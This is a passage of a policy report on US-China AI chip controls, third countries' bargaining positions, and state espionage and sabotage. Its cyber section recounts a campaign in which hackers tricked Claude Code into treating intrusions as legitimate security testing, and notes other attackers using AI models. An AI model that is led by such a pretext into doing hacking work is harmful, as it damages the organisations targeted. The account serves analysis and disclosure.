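Congress moved to limit the president's freedom to relax the controls. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that by 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which still had to pass. According to the Business Times, the AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block licences for advanced chips, much as it can block arms sales. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking in advanced processors, and the Match Act would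 press allies to stop servicing Chinese chip-making machines. Support for the bills grew in November after Huang briefly resigned over his relationship with an executive whose Singapore company had been under US investigation for possible chip smuggling since 2024. The company denies wrongdoing.

### How many chips China makes, and how far its models trail

Huawei announces milestones but not total output, so outsiders must estimate Chinese production. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official who oversees export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. In September 2026 Huawei said that more than 1,000 "super-nodes", or groups of linked chips, based on its Ascend 910C were in use, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). The standard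 910C super-node holds 384 chips, so if all are full size, they contain about 384,000 chips. Nobody has independently confirmed the number, and it covers only one model. The two figures suggest that Huawei's output was in the hundreds of thousands of chips a year, well below the 3.4 million American chips that Chinese companies tried to buy.

Huawei also claims that its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, but Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* notes that the company has published no sales figures. Even if the claim is true, higher sales would be weak evidence of quality, because most H200s are stuck in Hong Kong. Huawei concedes that its individual chips are weaker than Nvidia's best, and China lacks access to the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Huawei makes up for some of this by linking more chips together, and a Morgan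 Stanley analyst cited by Inc. Russia thinks the gap between whole systems is narrowing. Huawei plans to release its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, in the first quarter of 2027 instead of late that year. It has scheduled successors for 2028 and 2029, each with roughly double the computing power of the one before.

Evaluators often measure how far Chinese models lag behind American ones by taking a Chinese model's test score and finding how much earlier an American model first reached it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, did this with an index that combines many benchmarks. At the start of 2026, it estimated that Chinese models had lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

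That average does not cover the models of 2026. It could also understate the real gap, since developers may tune models to well-known tests and American companies may keep their best systems private. A lag in months is hard to interpret when the pace of progress changes, because a seven-month lag means a larger difference between models when progress is fast.

### Do controls preserve a lead or build a competitor?

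Supporters of controls argue that a shortage of chips limits Chinese developers more than a shortage of talent does. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2025 that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had "arbitrarily large amounts of compute". Anthropic gains from controls on its rivals, but Tencent's president, Martin Lau, has also said the November 2026 rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express. The Institute for Progress expected China to add the equivalent of 1.3 million H100s in 2027, about half of it through rentals abroad. One of its experts thinks the rule could halve those rentals. If he is right, China would add about a quarter less compute that year.

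Huang has argued for years that shutting Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected home market in which to grow and improve its chips. Nvidia would profit from selling there, but officials have made related arguments. David Sacks, who served as Trump's AI adviser, thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to encourage China to make its own, according to Transformer. The Cairo Review adds that lost sales shrink American chip companies' research budgets, and notes that DeepSeek released strong models in late 2024 and early 2025 despite the controls.

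Beijing's treatment of the H200 weakens the argument for selling chips to China. Washington offered the chips and Beijing kept most of them out, so the Chinese government would probably have protected Huawei's market even without American controls. China had also been subsidising its chip industry through a national investment fund since 2014, eight years before the first broad controls. Critics of the controls can reply that Washington's repeated rule changes made Beijing cautious. Both points are probably true. China wanted its own chips before 2022, but its internet companies could buy Nvidia's and had little reason to accept worse Chinese ones. The controls gave Huawei customers and a sense of urgency that subsidies alone had not.

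How much this matters depends on how soon AI becomes decisive. If AGI is a few years away, slowing China now could be worthwhile even if it makes Huawei stronger in the 2030s. If AI spreads gradually through the economy, as electricity did, market share matters more, and driving away the largest foreign buyer looks like a mistake. According to Transformer, the Trump administration supported chip sales partly because several of its officials rejected the idea that AGI was imminent.

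Tracking which chips Chinese laboratories use to train their best models would give better evidence of whether controls speed self-reliance. If the laboratories moved to Huawei chips and their lag stayed the same or shrank, that would strongly support the view that they do. If they kept training on smuggled Nvidia chips and fell further behind, the case for controls would be stronger. The cut in rented compute offers a test. Existing providers have until February 2027 to obtain a licence or drop their Chinese customers, so any effect on new models should begin to show later that year.

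Another test is whether Huawei can sell abroad in volume. According to Kiến Thức, the company has no plans for large exports because it cannot meet demand at home. If it did start exporting in volume, Nvidia would face a competitor outside China too.

Nvidia's H200 chip could have provided a cleaner test if Chinese companies had been free to buy it, because researchers could have seen whether Huawei's orders fell, but Beijing restricted purchases. Smuggling complicates every test, because a steady lag could mean that controls do not work or that Chinese laboratories are getting around them. Better algorithms could also hide the effect of a shortage for a year or two.

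### What a complete split would mean

In scenarios that include a complete split, such as RAND's "Cold War 2", the United States and China do much the same work without relying on each other. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' *AI 2027*, a chip shortage pushes Beijing to pool its laboratories' compute in one state-run zone and steal an American model. Transformer found no sign of such pooling by spring 2026, and described Beijing's main AI plan as an effort to spread applications through the economy.

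Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a temporary split in a 2024 essay. Democracies would scale up AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips, then offer to share the benefits with countries that accepted democratic terms. According to the Cairo Review, anyone who expects Beijing to accept such a bargain will have "a rude awakening".

After a complete split, the United States and China would duplicate spending on chip designs, factories and software. China would also spend more on electricity, because it would need more of its weaker chips to do the same work. The United States would have to replace supplies that China controls, such as rare earths, which Beijing withheld in October 2025.

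Each government would also know less about the other's progress. American licensing records show who wanted chips and how many, including the 150,000 that Washington approved for Tencent and the 75,000 for Alibaba. Washington has no such records of purchases from Huawei. The location tracking in the Chip Security Act would cover only American chips, so a shift to Chinese ones would make any future cap on training compute harder to verify. Planners who cannot count a rival's chips tend to assume the worst, which gives them a reason to speed up their own AI development.

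The effect on safety is less certain. Many methods for testing models work on any hardware, because the tester only needs to examine a model's answers. The damage would be mainly political. Transformer reported that a Chinese participant at a 2025 AI conference in Shanghai said the opening line of the US AI Action Plan, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for Chinese advocates of guardrails. The Cairo Review argues that American controls block any international safety regime. This seems too strong, since in 2026 the US and Chinese governments kept talking while the chip dispute grew worse, and in September they agreed on an incident channel.

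A split could also leave China with less to lose from a war. TSMC makes Nvidia's H200 chip in Taiwan, so Chinese developers who depend on the chip would suffer if fighting closed the factories. Once they had a full domestic supply, they would lose much less, while American developers would remain exposed until their chips were made elsewhere. China would still have a strong reason to avoid war, however, because it would also put its exports to the rest of the world at risk.

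### De-risking or decoupling?

Bessent said in November 2026 that the United States did not want to decouple its economy from China's. "We just need to de-risk," he added. De-risking means ending dependence in a few sensitive areas while trading normally in everything else.

His description was fair at the time for the economy as a whole. The two governments had proposed lowering tariffs on about $30 billion of non-strategic imports from each other, although they had not set a starting date. Some trade remained even in the chip industry. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, expected about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

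In advanced AI chips, the result looked much more like decoupling. Nvidia had stopped shipping the best chips it could legally sell to China, and Beijing was keeping out most of those Nvidia had already sent. The range of goods and services treated as sensitive was also growing, from chips and chip-making machines to rented computing. In November 2026, The Straits Times reported that US lawmakers were close to a deal to ban Chinese cars. Since AI can go into almost any product, officials could extend the same reasoning to many more goods.

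If Congress passes the three chip bills, de-risking would become harder to reverse. Trump could approve H200 sales after a meeting with Xi because the decision was his. Under the AI Overwatch Act, Congress could block such licences, and a later president would have less to offer Beijing in return for concessions.

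## What can third countries do when AI supply divides into blocs?

The United States and China both depend on other countries for machines, minerals, electricity, money and customers for their AI industries. If the supply chain splits, other governments will have to decide whom to buy from and whom to supply.

### What third countries can bargain with

An asset gives a government more bargaining power the longer a buyer would need to replace it. By that measure, a country that makes chip equipment or memory is in a stronger position than one that offers land for data centres.

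| Asset | Examples of holders | How easily could a buyer replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-making machines | Netherlands, Japan | Not for years, since one Dutch company makes all the most advanced printing machines |
| Memory for AI chips | South Korea | Not for years, since Korean companies make most of it |
| Cheap energy and capital | Gulf states | Fairly easily, but few other investors have as much to spend |
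| Data-centre sites | Malaysia, Brazil | Within a few years, by building elsewhere |
| Minerals | Australia, Indonesia | Slowly, and China dominates the refining |
| Customers | India, European Union | Only in part, since few markets are as large |

Joining one bloc gives a country the best access to that bloc's technology, but leaves many later decisions to the bloc's leader. Buying from both powers protects a country if one of them cuts it off, but American law makes this hard for chips. In May 2025 BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could breach US export controls, because Huawei had probably relied on American technology to make them.

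A third option is for a country to build its own AI, which nearly always means training or adapting models on imported chips. The fourth is to pool money and bargaining power with other middle powers, countries with economic or technological weight that are not superpowers.

### The American rule of 16 November 2026

The United States narrowed these choices with its rule on overseas data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out two main restrictions on advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's H100, H200 and Blackwell, and on servers containing them.

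The first restriction, on data centres that provide "significant" compute to Chinese companies, applies worldwide. It also covers customers from Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, and companies whose ultimate parent is in any of these places. Suppliers need a licence if they know their chips are going to such a data centre. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. That equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The limit is low compared with the total compute rented by Chinese companies, which the Institute for Progress estimates was equivalent to several hundred thousand H100s in 2026.

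Several provisions make the limit hard to avoid. An operator cannot divide a Chinese customer's work among linked sites to stay below it. Under Holland & Knight's interpretation in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the limit also covers a non-Chinese customer that trains models for a Chinese company. If a data centre won't share its customer checks, the law presumes that its supplier knew about the forbidden use. An operator that starts serving Chinese companies after the chips arrive needs a licence at that point, as Morrison Foerster notes.

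The main exemption covers recommender systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop. It does not cover tools that generate new content, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*.

The second restriction covers all shipments of these chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a higher risk that buyers will divert them. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt but must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. Exempt companies are still subject to the worldwide limit on serving Chinese customers.

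US officials will weigh each application partly on how well the country enforces its export controls and cooperates with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Asianet Newsable reported. BIS also threatened governments that "tolerate evasion" with import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower standing in the US export control system. This gives a government reason to police its data centres on Washington's behalf even if it has no dispute with China.

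The rule also tightens checks on who can use foreign factories to make advanced chips. Chip designers based in Israel face immediate disruption unless they already have US approval, according to Holland & Knight. BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027 and could still amend the rule.

China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and accused Washington of interfering in trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). James Chen of Tamkang University in Taiwan told CNA that he thought Beijing would rather wait for Washington's next move (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*). Beijing's actions in October 2025 suggest what countermeasures could mean for other countries. After Washington extended its sanctions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, Beijing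 responded with sweeping controls on rare earths that would have required foreign manufacturers to seek Chinese approval to export some products containing even traces of Chinese material. The two governments shelved both measures under their truce, but a third country could easily face American and Chinese rules of this kind at once.

### What Washington and Beijing offer

In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote "full-stack" AI export packages. Groups of American companies would supply chips, data centres, models, security and applications together, with help from federal lenders. The administration has since added supply-chain coalitions, starting with the Pax Silica declaration of December 2025, whose signatories included Japan and South Korea. At a Manila summit in November 2026, Trump promoted deals to make India, Australia and Japan less dependent on any single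 foreign supplier of critical minerals, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*.

The most valuable part of the American offer is access to chips. On 23 November 2026 Washington approved 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar, compared with limits of 35,000 each for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates the year before, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026). Up to 200,000 of Qatar's chips will go into data centres that American companies own. The remainder, about a third, will go to QAI, the state-owned AI company, so Qatar will control much less compute than it hosts.

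American policy is also unpredictable, as the short life of the AI Diffusion Framework showed. On 20 November 2026 Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ. Three days later his administration approved the Qatar deal, which depends on American companies doing so. A data centre takes years to pay for itself, so its owner has to guess how several future administrations will treat it.

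China's strongest offer to third countries is the capable AI models that companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish for free. A government, university or business can download a model's weights, adapt the model and run it on its own machines. Beijing cannot take back a model once it has been downloaded, whereas Washington can refuse to renew a chip licence. However, Beijing could stop companies from publishing newer models, and those already published may reflect Chinese censorship.

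China's hardware offer is weaker, since Huawei cannot meet demand even at home. Beijing also makes a political offer, aimed largely at developing countries. In July 2025 it released a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which calls for shared infrastructure and help with skills, and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. Many poorer countries have had little say in AI rules made in Western capitals, and they lose nothing by taking part in Beijing's initiatives.

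A country can partly combine the two offers. The November rule depends on who receives the compute, so it does not by itself stop a Malaysian bank from running a Chinese model on Nvidia chips for its own customers. Buying hardware from both powers is much harder.

### The United Arab Emirates: capital in exchange for access

The UAE chose the American side early. Its leading AI company, G42, began removing Chinese equipment and sold its holdings in China before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in 2024. In July 2026 the US Commerce Department moved the UAE into the group of its closest export control partners. The department allowed G42, G42's cloud business Core42, and eight American companies building in the country to buy advanced chips without a licence.

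That access lasts until 6 April 2027, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026). To keep it after that, G42 and Core42 must either become American companies or win renewed approval, and the rule does not define what becoming an American company means. Export control specialists had never seen such a clause, according to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026). June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep its current status rather than restructure the company.

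The UAE depends almost entirely on American suppliers, because almost all its advanced compute runs on Nvidia chips and much of the software is American. It plans a five-gigawatt campus near Abu Dhabi, including a one-gigawatt cluster, Stargate UAE, whose first 200 megawatts were due in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). In return, the UAE has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and its AI investment fund, MGX, has backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

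Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute argues that integrating with America's compute network will give the Gulf more autonomy over time. The April deadline is a good test of his view. If Washington renews access without demanding control of G42, Emirati money has bought some influence. The ownership stakes alone look too small to bring influence, since Anthropic's October 2026 filing for a share sale listed no Gulf investor with 5% or more.

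Data centres in the Gulf are also vulnerable to attack. Strikes in March 2026, during the war with Iran, damaged two Amazon facilities in the UAE, and in September the company said it could not restore some of the data stored there.

### Malaysia: serving both sides until Washington objected

Malaysia tried to serve both powers. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* reports that the country has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021. The government has approved 117 projects, which together could draw up to 23,500 megawatts. Mustaffa (2026) reported in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* that data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of all approved investment, or RM123.5 billion (S$38.9 billion), in the first nine months of 2026. Across all industries, the United States was the largest foreign investor, with about RM60 billion, while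 China and Singapore each contributed about RM38 billion.

The United States had already put pressure on Malaysia over chips. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced plans for a national AI system using Huawei's Ascend chips, and her office soon withdrew the remarks. After the November 2026 rule, the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said "We will comply", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. When the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over chip smuggling, and six related entities, Malaysia told data centres not to host or serve them.

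Compliance will take some time, because the trade ministry does not yet know which Chinese companies use Malaysian data centres. Operators have never had to report this, and most are bound by confidentiality agreements, according to an analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The government plans to make operators disclose their electricity use and how many controlled chips they import, but the bill may not reach parliament until 2027.

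Estimates of the damage vary. A former project manager in Shanghai told Mustaffa that up to half of the data-centre capacity that companies in South-east Asia have contracted for "may not happen". He is a single anonymous source, and he said operators sometimes reserve more electricity than they need in order to lock in its price, so some of that capacity might never have been built anyway. The Malaysian bank CIMB estimated that in a worst case, in which data centres are disrupted for six months and a quarter of construction is postponed, Malaysia's growth in 2027 would be 0.19 percentage points lower. The economy was growing at 5.5% in late 2026, so the country could absorb such a loss, although it would fall heavily on the southern state of Johor, where many of the data centres are.

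### The Netherlands: an indispensable supplier with limited freedom

Even the Netherlands has tightened its export controls after American pressure, though it is probably the third country best placed to set its own terms, because ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell one of these machines to China, and in 2023 it began to require licences for some older models as well.

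This was an expensive choice, because China bought more than a third of what ASML sold in 2024. Even at the lower share ASML expected for 2026, a complete ban on sales to China would hurt the company and deprive China of machines it cannot yet make.

The United States has its own leverage over ASML because the company's machines contain American parts, including light sources from an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, and because the Netherlands relies on American protection through NATO. The Cairo Review says the Netherlands and Japan were drawn into the dispute unwillingly and have resisted some American demands, including limits on what their citizens may do for Chinese customers. In September 2024 the Dutch government took over from Washington the formal licensing decisions for two older ASML models, but its policy still largely followed the American one.

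China can put pressure on the Netherlands too. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took special powers over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen, because it feared the company's technology and production would leave Europe. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, carmakers warned they would run short of simple chips, and in November the Dutch government suspended the measure. If Congress passes the Match Act, the Dutch will face Chinese pressure again, with far more at stake. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that the bill probably crosses a "red line" for Beijing.

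### Could middle powers restrain both giants?

Scenarios about AGI seldom give third countries much to decide. In RAND's "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads", the allies share in American success. Sullivan and Feldman treat other countries largely as markets where American systems should spread. In *AI 2027*, America's allies learn that they have seen only outdated models while the real work went on in secret. The Cairo Review raised a similar worry that real laboratories would keep their most advanced systems private and allied governments would not know how close anyone was to AGI.

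Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, argued in January 2026 that democracies should cooperate on AI so they don't have to choose between the great powers and the giant cloud companies. Such a group could share data centres, train models together and negotiate jointly for chips. It would need permission only from the chip supplier.

Some campaigners against superintelligence would go much further and have middle powers restrain both the United States and China. Members of a coalition would promise not to build superintelligence and would open their data centres to inspection. They would withhold equipment, memory chips and market access from any country that kept trying to build it. Each new member would make it harder to stay outside, until Washington and Beijing preferred to sign.

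Some middle powers have more leverage over AI supply than is usually assumed, but they may be unable to use it effectively. If South Korea stopped exporting memory, production of AI chips would fall sharply within months, but its government could not bear the consequences. Korean companies would lose their best customers, and the country depends on American troops for its defence. An embargo on Dutch chipmaking machines would take longer to work because chip factories already have hundreds of them, though they would gradually need parts and repairs. If superintelligence were only a few years away, the embargo might take effect too late.

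The members would also want different things. The UAE has invested in the laboratories that the coalition would have to stop, and South Korea and the Netherlands profit from every new chip factory. Any member could gain by leaving and selling what the others withheld. Malaysia's response to a single American rule is another reason for doubt, since within ten days its ministers had promised to comply and told companies to cut off the blacklisted firms.

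Middle powers could still help if the United States or China wanted limits on AI. They could host inspectors, design tests independently of both sides, and refuse to sell to companies that broke an agreement. The Netherlands and South Korea could be especially useful because their companies know where much of the world's advanced chip equipment and memory goes. This role depends on a US–Chinese agreement, which does not yet exist.

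### What blocs do to the spread and safety of AI

Blocs are likely to slow the spread of the largest data centres more than the spread of AI itself. A developing country may wait months for a chip licence, but it can download a Chinese model the same day. The November rule, which withdrew the Diffusion Framework, removed a control on exporting the weights of some advanced American models, according to Holland & Knight. American companies could therefore compete by publishing more models, but many prefer to keep their best ones private.

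A country that rents its AI from foreign companies may gain the benefits as quickly as one with its own data centres, but it will have less control over prices and over what happens in a dispute. The American exemption pushes the five named countries towards renting because it favours American cloud companies over local ones.

The customer checks may be the most useful part of the rule for safety. Data centres will have to identify who uses large amounts of compute and who ultimately owns the customer, and Malaysia plans to count the data centres' chips. Inspectors would need similar information to verify a cap on training. At present, the checks are designed to detect Chinese ownership rather than dangerous work, so a reckless developer from a permitted country would pass. Governments could later use the same records to ask what a customer was training, but China has little reason to accept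 a monitoring system that Washington designed to exclude Chinese companies.

Separate supply chains could also produce separate safety institutions. Britain launched international AI safety meetings in 2023, which led to a network of government testing institutes. China presented its own network of safety organisations in Paris in February 2025, according to the Cairo Review. Third countries that use models from both blocs have the strongest interest in making the two sets of tests comparable, and they could start by publishing results for American and Chinese models side by side.

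## How do spying and covert sabotage go on without open war?

The United States and China argue openly about chips while their intelligence services secretly break into each other's networks. An attacker keeps such acts in the gray zone, short of open war, by avoiding clear attribution, mass casualties and a declared aim. Clear attribution would give the victim proof to act on, and mass casualties would push almost any government to retaliate. A declared aim, such as a demand that the United States stop arming Taiwan, would make the break-in an ultimatum.

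### Why neither side stops

The victim of a state-backed hack usually has a good idea who did it. Deniability still matters, because the accused government can reject the charge and the victim's government can choose not to press it. Working through private companies makes denial easier. On 26 August 2026 the US Justice Department said it had seized internet domains used by a Chinese company, Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology, according to Outlook India's *China-Linked Hackers Breached US Agencies, Targeted NASA And Senate, Says DOJ*. The department said the company's clients included China's civilian intelligence agency and its armed forces. The Chinese embassy replied that it was not familiar with the details and Beijing opposes all cyberattacks.

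Hacking attempts are also cheap. A Chinese start-up of about ten people sold hacking software for 300,000 to 500,000 yuan ($44,500 to $74,000) to at least four hacking groups, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. Failed attempts also have few consequences for the hackers. US investigators say the Nanjing hackers failed to get into NASA's networks in 2019 and broke into three Energy Department laboratories in 2024. In March 2026 they tried and failed to enter the Senate's networks.

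Victims often prefer to keep quiet. A company that admits a break-in may lose customers, and a government that publicises one comes under pressure to respond and may reveal how it found out. Governments that spy themselves also have little reason to treat spying as an act of war. On 4 December 2026 The New York Times reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of breaching several US agencies, including networks used by the CIA and FBI. Trump said "We spy on China, they spy on us", according to Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex*.

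### Five kinds of act, from mildest to most severe

| Act | What the victim loses | Public evidence between the United States and China, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Secrets | Extensive, though Beijing denies it |
| Copying a model through its outputs | Part of its technical lead | Detailed US accusations, which Beijing calls groundless |
| Theft of model weights | Sole control of the model | No confirmed case at a leading laboratory |
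| Access planted in infrastructure | Nothing at first, but the attacker could do damage later | Detailed US accusations, and a similar Chinese one against the United States |
| Sabotage | Equipment, data or time | No confirmed case against an AI project |

The ranking is based on how close each act comes to war. A ranking by effect on the AI race could be different, since a stolen model might change the balance more than a power cut would.

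### Spying, and what AI has changed about it

Salt Typhoon is the Western name for a Chinese state-backed group that broke into American telecoms companies and compromised US officials' calls and text messages, according to SC Media's *US critical infrastructure attacks reportedly acknowledged by China*. In August 2025 CISA, the US cyber defence agency, and foreign partners described a sustained Chinese campaign to gain long-term access to critical networks around the world. Beijing routinely denies such accusations.

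Encrypted data may be worth stealing even if spies cannot yet read it. The US National Security Agency (NSA) has warned that adversaries are collecting such data in the hope of decrypting it later. On 2 December 2026 it added that discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to encryption, although not an immediate one.

AI has mainly reduced the labour that spying requires. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group the company labelled GTG-1002. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations beginning in mid-September 2025, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, according to Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* (2025). They tricked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, into treating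 the work as legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in for only a few important decisions. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded.

Anthropic said "with high confidence" that the Chinese government was behind the campaign. The Chinese embassy called this "unfounded speculation", and no independent agency had confirmed the attribution when Fox Business reported it. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, praised the company's openness but asked how it had identified the attackers. The account of what the model did is better supported than the attribution, because Anthropic could see how its own product was being used but had to work out who was behind the accounts.

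US officials made a broader claim in November 2026, when Bessent said hackers were using "dangerous" Chinese AI models in cyberattacks, AsiaOne reported. The best public support comes from TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm, which obtained scripts and logs showing that hackers affiliated with the Chinese government used DeepSeek's models throughout their operations. The firm says state-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began handing routine tasks to AI. AI may not have caused the whole increase, though, and TeamT5 could not always identify the model. Chinese hackers also use American AI. One group used Claude Code to move through a Taiwanese technology company's systems, and hackers working for another company consulted ChatGPT while attacking a Western think tank.

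Artex, the tool in the December report on the CIA and FBI breaches, is hard to tie to any government. According to Republic World, a Chinese engineer released it in the summer of 2026 to help organisations defend themselves, and attackers then adapted it. The extent of the breaches was still unclear.

### Copying models and stealing them

Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of another, usually stronger, one. On 8 September 2026 CISA, the NSA and the FBI accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024, and named six companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. The companies extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, in millions of exchanges, according to MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*.

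The published evidence leaves it doubtful that this distillation counts as state practice. The agencies said only that it took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", not that Beijing ordered it. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called distillation a common practice that American companies also use, and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. The ministry is right that the technique is common, but the American complaint is partly about access. The agencies say the Chinese companies spread their requests over many routes to get around US providers' rules.

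US officials disagree about how much distillation matters. CISA's acting director warned that it could close the gap with American companies, while Bessent said China "can never get ahead" by copying. Both could be right, because a developer that learns from a stronger model can catch up faster but needs the stronger model to exist first. Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese models trail by about seven months includes whatever they gained from distillation, and nobody has published a good estimate of how long the lag would be without it.

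The agencies advised American laboratories to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect malicious copying, to make the copied material less useful. This is close to a mild form of covert sabotage, and it could harm ordinary customers whom a laboratory mistakes for copiers. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, had already doubted in May that Washington's plans would frighten Chinese laboratories.

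A rival that stole a model's weights would have the model without paying to train it. RAND (2024) identified 38 ways to attack the weights and compared how five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the best-resourced states, would fare. It estimated that an amateur would have a less than 20% chance of succeeding by exploiting an existing flaw in a laboratory's machine-learning software, while a leading cyber power would have a more than 80% chance. It also defined five levels of security, each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker than the one before.

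In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security at OpenAI and Anthropic was at or below level 3, which might stop criminals but not a highly capable state (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, 2026). Reuters could not verify the report (Daily Sabah, *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*). Anthropic told Reuters that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's systems (The Straits Times, *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*). But Anthropic had conceded in its August risk report that its security was not enough to stop government-backed hackers using advanced techniques, and said that no leading developer had reached the required level.

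No government or company has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen a leading laboratory's model weights, as China does in *AI 2027*. The lack of confirmation is weak evidence that no theft has happened, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the victim may never notice. A laboratory that did notice would have reasons to keep quiet. Stolen weights would be worth less to China than to a country with plenty of chips, because serving a model to users takes compute and China's shortage of advanced chips would limit how widely it could use the model.

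### Access planted in water and power systems

NSA (2024) and its partner agencies reported that Volt Typhoon, another Chinese state-backed group, had entered the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations, in some cases years earlier. The agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt or destroy equipment in a major crisis or conflict with the United States, because its targets and behaviour did not fit ordinary espionage. They inferred this purpose, but the inference is strong, since a water utility holds little information that an intelligence service would want.

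Beijing had usually blamed the Volt Typhoon hacks of US infrastructure on criminals, according to the Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks*. But at the meeting, held in Geneva in December 2024, Chinese officials linked the hacks to growing American support for Taiwan, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Schneier (2025), *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*. Their remarks were indirect, but a former US official said most of the American delegation took them as a tacit admission and a warning. The sources are anonymous and American. If they are right, Beijing used its access to US infrastructure as a threat while still publicly denying responsibility.

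China's foreign ministry similarly accuses the US National Security Agency (NSA) of attacking China's National Time Service Center and planting the means to disrupt it, according to *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper. China's security ministry has claimed "solid evidence", and the foreign ministry complains that Washington has never responded. Outsiders cannot confirm the accusation from what Beijing has said, although the United States has the ability to carry out such an operation.

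Exposure has not stopped Volt Typhoon. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* that the group built the new network in a campaign that affected Energy Department facilities and utilities, and that researchers traced the campaign over three years. McLaughlin (2026) reports in *A breakthrough for the group on the trail of Chinese hackers* that researchers at the telecoms company Lumen found the hackers took a new path through other people's devices each time they approached a target.

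### Has anyone sabotaged an AI project?

As of early December 2026, no government or company had publicly confirmed that a state had covertly sabotaged an AI project. The strikes that damaged Amazon's data centres in the UAE in March 2026 came during an open war. TIME's *Exclusive Report* describes the closest claim, from a 2025 report by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government. Officials and data-centre operators told the firm that attackers had stolen intellectual property from one American AI data centre and, in a separate failed attack, had targeted a component whose loss would have shut a similar site for months. The claims are second-hand and the companies are unnamed.

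The report also claimed that a $20,000 attack could disable a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year. TIME could not show how, because the details were redacted. The report added that China makes many of the replacement parts and could prolong the outage with shipping delays that looked like an ordinary supply problem.

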